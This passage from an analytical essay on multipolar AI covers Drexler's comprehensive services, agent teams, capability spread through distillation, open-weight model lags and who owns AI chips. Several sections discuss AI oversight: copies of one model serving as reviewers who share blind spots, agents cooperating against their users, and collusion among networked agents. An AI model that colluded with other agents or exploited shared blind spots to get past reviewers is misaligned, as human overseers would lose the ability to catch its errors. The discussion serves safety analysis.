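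The technology has been very lumpy, in that one kind of model took over translation, summarising, programming help and many other tasks that once had their own specialised systems. Ownership has been less lumpy, since several companies sell such models. Hanson's post is useful for keeping the two questions separate. Drexler was wrong about the systems, but a few general models competing for customers are still far from a single agent in charge.

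### Is a team of copies a collection of services?

Teams of agents make it harder to say which side was right. A team may include a planner, several programmers and a reviewer, which resembles Drexler's collection of services. Yet every member may be a copy of the same model with different instructions and tools. In 2019 Drexler advised looking at the services a system provides and setting aside how it works inside. By that standard the team counts as a collection of services, but a team built from one model does not fit his forecast that different services would come from different systems.

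Drexler's model is general as a whole because its parts cover different areas, whereas each member of a team of copies could do almost any of the jobs. Working together mainly gives the copies more time, more attempts and more room for information. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sent several helpers to search for information at the same time. On an internal test the team scored 90% higher than a single agent, but such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also said that most programming tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did, much as Ngo would have expected.

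The largest difference concerns safety. Drexler wanted diverse systems because they could check each other. He contrasted them with general agents that might share so much knowledge and so many objectives that they were effectively one agent. Copies of one model come close to that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer misses 10% of serious errors. If two reviewers are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. If half of the errors each one misses are due to a shared blind spot, about 5% will get past both, so the second reviewer catches only about half of what the first missed. If all their blind spots are the same, the full 10% will get past both.

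Different instructions, different information and extra training can make copies of a model less alike, as Drexler noted in 2023. A developer can also give the reviewer no memory of earlier jobs, which makes it harder for the agents to cooperate against their users. Using models from rival companies may help more, but those models learned from much of the same writing and may still share mistakes. A team of copies therefore divides work like a collection of services, but it provides much less of the independent checking that led Drexler to recommend such collections.

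### Later versions of the idea

Drexler has since developed the recommendation under the name "open agency". In this design, some models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and agents with limited tasks carry it out while other systems monitor the results. General models can fill all the AI roles, so the design does not depend on his failed 2019 forecast about separate systems. In later essays he has continued to argue that AI is better understood as a resource that people can organise than as a creature with its own ambitions. He reasons that evolution selected animals for survival, whereas developers select AI systems for how well they do their tasks.

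How many organisations will adopt such a design depends largely on how much its extra steps slow decisions. A critic of the 2023 review argued that an open agency would take longer to observe, decide and act than a unified agent would, so people might need unified agents of their own for protection against hostile ones. This applies Gwern's point about delay to a military setting. The argument is weaker for building a power station or choosing a medical policy, where spending a few hours comparing plans would make little difference.

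In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is fully general by itself. They called this "patchwork AGI". The agents would have different skills and tools, and would hand work to each other. This is close to Drexler's claim that general ability belongs to the whole collection of services, but with agents as the parts.

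The hypothesis is more plausible than the 2019 version in one respect, because agents can now find tools, exchange messages and delegate work without engineers designing every connection. But individual models are already very general, which damaged Drexler's forecast and is also a problem for this hypothesis, since a network may mostly add speed and scale. It would be clearest that a network adds general ability if it could reliably do important kinds of work that its best member could not do even with the same tools and the same total computing.

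Drexler had stressed the safety advantages of building AI from many parts, but warned that interacting services might begin to act like an agent nobody intended. Tomašev and colleagues focused on that danger. If several companies own the agents in a network, testing each agent separately may not reveal what they will do together, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The group proposed controlled markets in which agents trade under rules, with records that auditors can inspect, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight to detect collusion.

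## How fast capabilities spread between developers and into open-weight models

A network of agents with several owners can form only if several companies have capable models. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely that was. Hanson expected followers to pick up most of what a leader learned. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to differ too much to use one another's discoveries, so a leading project's discoveries would stay within that project.

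### Sharing knowledge and sharing methods

Their argument covered both the content a system has learned and the algorithms by which it learns and thinks. Yudkowsky noted that every project at the AI conferences of the time had its own design, and he could hardly imagine two of the systems even exchanging facts. He thought a common design would help less than one might expect, because two systems that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts, so their thoughts would end up in different languages. He expected the problem to grow as systems became more sophisticated. He also thought improvements to a system's code would be hard to sell to someone whose system worked differently, so a project that improved itself would keep the gains.

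Hanson replied that almost every technology begins in many styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. Inventors once built steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He expected developers to settle on similar designs once AI was good enough to sell, which would make content and algorithms easier to share.

The 2023 review of the debate sided with Hanson on both points. By then nearly all the leading systems were neural networks, mostly built on the transformer, so a better transformer could improve speech recognition, image analysis and language models at once. Developers also reused content by connecting networks trained on images to language models, and by averaging the weights of image generators descended from the same original to merge them.

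Some commenters disputed the verdict on content. One thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Another cited research in which averaging weights had also worked for language models, but only if the models shared a starting point and early training. This is a serious restriction, because two models trained separately may store the same knowledge in quite different weights, and averaging those weights would then destroy it.

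Yudkowsky was therefore largely right about the models' internals. But people can also transfer knowledge between language models by training one on text that any other generates. By 2023 hobbyists were using GPT-4 to write training examples for versions of Llama. This method loses some of the original model's knowledge, but it requires no access to that model's weights and can work without its owner's consent. Hanson was right about algorithms and partly right about content. Knowledge does move between rival systems, but mainly through text, and developers still train most new models from scratch.

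### OpenAI's plan to spread AI

OpenAI's founders deliberately tried to bring about a world in which many actors had AI. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They encouraged their researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents. Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued in an interview that if everyone had AI, no small group could gain overwhelming power from it.

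In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, by getting useful technology to more people sooner. He thought its effects would be more mixed as very advanced AI came closer. Openness would make it less likely that one group captured all the benefits, but it would also shrink the leader's head start, and a leader with rivals close behind cannot easily slow down for safety. He saw fewer drawbacks in sharing safety techniques.

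In a January 2016 email that OpenAI published in 2024, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense for the company to become less open as AI got closer. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but the company did not have to share the science. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse. It never published GPT-3's weights, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI published weights again in August 2025, for gpt-oss, but the research group Epoch AI scored that model well below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed.

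Other companies have been just as changeable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open-source AI the path forward in a July 2024 essay. Meta then released its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Baidu did the opposite, dropping its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed. Companies publish weights when it suits their business, so a principled commitment to openness explains little of how capabilities have spread.

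### How followers catch up

Most of the spread has been unplanned. Because developers use similar designs, a follower who learns of an improvement can usually apply it. Published papers describe many improvements, and researchers take knowledge of others with them when they change jobs. Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people in Silicon Valley go home and discuss the latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. Lambert adds that Chinese developers share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's models.

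Followers also gain a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first one did. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to work from. OpenAI revealed even less about how it had trained o1, but 130 days after the first version came out, DeepSeek published R1. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1.

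Copying still takes time. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Followers must also find out which ideas work at their own scale. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research.

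The leaders can copy too, since they read the followers' papers, hire their researchers and examine their open models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Sharing in both directions fits Hanson's picture well, but it does not necessarily help followers catch up, because leaders and followers can advance at the same pace.

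### What distillation adds

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In its original, stricter sense, distillation also uses the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next word, but customers of a closed model usually see only the text.

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 62.1% for a distilled model with 32 billion weights. Distillation can therefore transfer a particular skill with very little compute, but a small model keeps much less of the larger model's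 broader knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several across a wide range of skills. Leading companies have about ten times as much computing power as many of their followers. If distillation made a follower's computing power go four times as far (an invented figure), the tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold, greatly narrowing the gap but not closing it.

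The data needed for distillation is affordable. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. If Claude had written all 100 billion, they would have cost about $2 million at the October 2026 price of Opus 5.5, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A follower can copy a teacher model's solutions, but it still has to build practice tasks and pay for its own model to attempt them. Distillation alone also cannot take a follower past the leader, though it may free up money for research that could.

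How much the strongest Chinese models owe to distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, made a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Within a week, researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). All the accusers have an interest in the answer, since they either compete with Moonshot or want to protect an American lead.

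Attempts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, relays a November Reuters report based on unnamed sources. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for Moonshot to collect training data from their models, and that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If the sources are right, Moonshot found distillation useful enough to look for other models to distill. The switch would also illustrate how hard distillation is to stop when there are several leading developers, because a follower blocked from some models can use others.

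### How closely the leaders follow one another

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a single capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A statistical program then finds the values that best fit all the known results, using a curve of this form:

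expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Since September 2024, the highest score on the scale has risen by about 14 points a year.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates. For each model that set a record between September 2024 and April 2026, it shows how many months passed before a closed model from another company, and then an open-weight model, scored at least as high.

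| Record | Closed rival | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 5.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2 (Qwen3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 0.5 (o3) | 3.8 (Qwen3) |
| o3, April 2025 | 7.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 9.4 (Kimi K2.5) |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 5.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.6 (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.0 (GLM-5.1) |
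| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 1.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.0 (GLM-5.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0.8 (GPT-5.2) | 7.9 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4.1 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7.1 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 3.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.2 (Claude Fable 5) | Not by early August |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Not by early August |

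Closed models from rival developers matched half the records within about three and a half months. The longest-lasting record, set by o3, stood for seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in under three months, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI set 10 of the 12 records, and its rivals eventually matched all 10.

Users' ratings of the models are similarly close. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026) cites ratings from Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481, with xAI's and Google's in between. The 22-point gap means that Anthropic's model should win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's. DeepSeek's best model, 79 points behind Anthropic's, should win about 39% against it.

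Money alone does not guarantee a place in this group. Meta, one of the richest companies, was about five months behind the frontier in July 2024 and more than 19 months behind by February 2026. Its Muse Spark model then reached a level that Google had passed less than five months earlier. So a company with enough resources can fall far behind and recover quickly, which supports Hanson's view that good ideas do not stay private for long.

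### How to measure an open-weight lag

The usual method, which Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day anyone could first download a model's weights to the first day a closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The method therefore gives a shorter lag just after an open release than just before the next one.

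The measured lag also depends on how one treats an open model that scores between two closed ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 between an OpenAI model from 5 February and a stronger one from 5 March. At its release in July, Kimi K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind if compared with the weaker model, or 4.4 months behind if compared with the stronger one. Raschka's method gives the shorter figure because it looks for a closed model at least as good as the open one. The table of records above gives longer lags because it counts forward from the day a closed model set a record until an open one cleared it.

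Epoch AI's results make the gap between open and closed models look larger in points than in months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months, or eight points. But at 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's earlier figure of three months corresponded to seven points, or about six months of progress. Both measures are correct. The figure in months measures how recently a closed model was at the open model's level, and the figure in points measures how far the best closed model has moved beyond it.

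Other groups have measured narrower abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with that of earlier closed models. It used short tasks that each test a particular skill and longer exercises in which a model must break into a simulated company network in up to 32 steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison for the later GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also assessed several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose results appear in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

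Another comparison, from 2026, uses 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each threshold. It separates public tests, whose questions anyone can find, from private ones.

| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
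| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| May 2026 | Digital Watch | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
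| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The choice of tests matters as much as the method. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Using another of the company's indexes, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind, compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. Agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is particularly good, make up more than half the weight of this second index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

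All the lags in this table and the table of records are under a year. Someone who believed in 2008 that a project's improvements would stay inside it should find this very surprising. The expectation that capabilities would spread fast has therefore held, at least for released models. The lags don't measure how far ahead the leading companies' stronger, unreleased models are.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's 2026 figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025, but AISI warned that open models had not yet matched the large jump in hacking ability seen in April 2026 with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

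*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. Each era begins with a big advance by a closed developer, and the others then work out how it was done. In each era, the paper finds, open models took about half as long to catch up as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper uses as the start of the agent era. The pattern depends heavily on that choice. GPT-5.2 came out soon after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the paper's tests, and open models took six months to match it. Three eras are also very little evidence for a trend.

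A model's lag behind the frontier does not show whether it is good enough for a particular job. Cloutier and colleagues write that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. By August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Open models can keep gaining users even if the lag stays the same, because six-month-old frontier models can do more and more work.

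### Reasons to doubt the short lags

Developers can tune their models for well-known tests by creating thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble the questions, or they may train on the questions themselves by accident. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests will understate how far open models lag. The 17-benchmark comparison supports that suspicion, since the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests. Lambert reports many complaints of this kind about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose.

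Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well to unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but independent testers have found something similar. Open models did worse in UK AISI's long hacking exercises than on its short tasks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models.

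Other errors can make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' computers to keep their questions secret, and faults in the set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private test, which may have inflated its results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its testing software to suit them. These errors probably don't explain the whole difference between public and private tests, but they make the figure of 8 to 10 months less certain.

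Followers depend on the leading developers to show which ideas work, and they train on answers from the leaders' models. The spread of capabilities has so far depended partly on the leaders' wish to sell as widely as possible. If the leaders sold their best models only to selected customers, followers would lose the chance to study those models and train on their answers. Chip controls could also slow the followers.

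The strongest open models also come mainly from one country. Lambert points out that they were almost always Meta's until about 2025, and that the ones people discuss have all been Chinese since then. CAISI noted in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier, so the releases would not end if one company stopped publishing its weights, though they might if the Chinese government decided to stop them. American open models were much further behind for most of 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, got a score on Epoch AI's index that Google's closed models had passed 14 months earlier. Amazon narrowed the gap in December with Ergo, which Raschka puts at 177 days behind the closed frontier, roughly three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

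Published weights can come with conditions. Anyone may use, modify and share Kimi K3, but TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Larger products must also display its branding. Companies can use the model internally without meeting these terms.

### Did open models stay cheaper?

In AISI's July tests, open models cost much less than closed ones of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The same month, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's votes and cost 40% less.

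These comparisons are with flagship models, the most expensive ones that closed developers sell. Customers who want a lower price would consider those developers' small models instead, which improved quickly in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2, seven points above DeepSeek V4 Pro and about one below Kimi K3. After its 80% price cut, Luna cost roughly a twentieth as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger saving than a 40% discount on an Opus model.

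By late 2026, open models were still cheaper than the closed flagships but no longer reliably cheaper than closed models of similar ability. The rising cost of renting AI chips may have put them at a further disadvantage. An independent company that runs open models has to cover that cost, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can sell below cost for a while to win customers. Moonshot's licence may also keep the price of Kimi K3 higher by weakening competition between the independent companies that run it.

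Customers have other reasons to choose open weights. They can run a model on their own computers without sending private data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. The developer cannot change or withdraw a copy they have downloaded.

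## Who owns and who uses the computing power

A company that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it, and a developer needs far more of them to train a new one. Knowledge of how to build AI can therefore spread widely while a few companies keep most of the hardware.

### What the scenarios assumed about hardware

On Yudkowsky's view in the debate with Hanson, owning hardware would bring very little power. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. He thought a mind designed by a superintelligence could run on a substantially smaller machine. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. If he was right, whoever found the algorithms could run them in a basement, and nobody could stop them by controlling the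 supply of computers.

Hanson thought AI advanced mainly by running old methods with more computation as hardware got cheaper. On that view, an AI project would need a lot of computers, and it would matter who owned them.

Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, 17 times as much as two years earlier. A good desktop processor from 2008 could do perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second and an H100 does about 10¹⁵, so OpenAI was using as much computing power as roughly 35 billion of those processors.

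This does not strictly refute Yudkowsky, whose estimate was about what a well-designed mind would need. He also said he could not rule out a large agency building the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware. Arguably, researchers in 2008 would have made rapid progress with today's algorithms, even on the machines they had. But anyone who expected, as he did, that algorithms would matter most would have been very surprised by how much developers gained from buying more chips.

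The many-actor texts contain much less about who would own the hardware. Hanson assumed that his emulations could rent hardware in competitive markets. Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang", in which enough computers to run vast numbers of copies already exist when somebody writes human-level software. That concerns the amount of hardware, and his multipolar chapter gives the income to owners of capital in general. Drexler ended his 2019 report by arguing that a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably exceed the basic capacity of a human brain, which made hardware look like a minor obstacle. Christiano made no forecast about hardware owners in either of his posts.

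None of the four writers built a scenario around a handful of owners of computing power. Hanson came closest by citing Marx and Engels' prediction of a few giant firms, but only to cast doubt on such predictions.

### Five companies own most of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these five companies "hyperscalers" because of the size of their data centres. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts each chip's rated speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

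Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, chips that Google designs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

These figures are approximate. Two chips with the same rated speed can differ a lot in memory and software, and the count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Subtracting the hyperscalers' and Chinese companies' shares leaves about 24% for everyone else, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

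The Chinese figure also excludes smuggled chips. By one uncertain estimate, smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Chinese companies already owned the equivalent of about a million H100s, so even several years of smuggling at that rate would leave them far behind the hyperscalers. More importantly, the figure excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

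### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from hyperscalers and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and both companies use many chips to choose the advertisements, posts and videos that people see.

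The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
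| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more certain ones because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of uncertainty.

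The five medians add up to about 6.13 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes a quarter of a year. The five developers' combined share was then:

6.13 million / 16 million ≈ 38%

If data centres take two quarters to install new chips, only about 12 million chips were operating and the leading laboratories' share rises to 51%. The claim that most AI computing happens outside those laboratories therefore depends partly on installation time.

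A second calculation measures how evenly the five developers share what they use. Let s₁ to s₅ be each developer's share of their combined total. The effective number of equal-sized competitors is:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

N would be 5 if all five were the same size, and about 1.5 if one had 80% and the others 5% each. The actual shares are roughly 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. Their squares add up to 0.222, so N is about 4.5. Even if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, N would still be about 3.6.

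So no developer dominated this group in computing power at the end of 2025, which is what believers in a many-actor world would have hoped for. But the calculation leaves out competition from outside the group, and the figures are now a year old. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and Anthropic was also expanding rapidly.

### Renting from a rival

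Renting computing power lets a company compete at the frontier without first building data centres. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana. It also rented chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from another competitor, SpaceX. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate.

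SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly because it had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could rent out Colossus 1 and still develop its own models.

A single contract can noticeably change who is able to compete, even if no chips change owners. Colossus 1 provided about half of the computing power that SpaceXAI used in December 2025. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table above would lower the effective number of competitors from 4.5 to 4.2.

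Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power can end quickly. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either side could terminate the agreements with 90 days' notice. The terms had changed by October, when Anthropic published its own prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), put the new price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers in full. Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May.

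It would be hard to replace by then. The two agreements cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to other suppliers at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. Anthropic has arranged another $213.8 billion of capacity that either depends on conditions such as the suppliers' financing and approvals or can be terminated. Only about $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027.

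SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, its largest customer. Hanson expected such ties between firms to limit any one competitor's lead, and SpaceX would lose a lot of money by cutting off this rival. But that protects Anthropic less when chips are scarce, because SpaceX could rent them to someone else or use them to train Grok. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

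Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If it does, it will depend less on other companies' data centres, but it will still need a chip supplier.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The US government can restrict access to hardware even when its owner wants to rent it out. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, but a new rule restricted that on 19 November 2026.

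As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It applies worldwide, including when someone resells a chip or a data centre that already has the chips takes on a Chinese customer. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

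The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A company cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading its work over many small sites, because data centres networked to work as a unit are counted together.

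The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also say that Z.AI (Zhipu AI) had hoped to finish a model with about 3 trillion weights by the end of 2026, and that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule, partly because of American companies' measures against distillation.

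These reports came out a week after the rule took effect, so they are forecasts of harm, not measurements. The government may grant some licences, and developers can look for ways to manage with fewer chips. That same week, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let it match models three to four times its size. If the restrictions do cause harm, the gaps between Chinese releases and the open-weight lag should both grow longer in 2027.

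Hanson's assumption of a competitive hardware market already looks wrong for Chinese developers. Many data centre operators would rent to them but now need the American government's permission to do so at any useful scale.

### Many model makers, few chip owners

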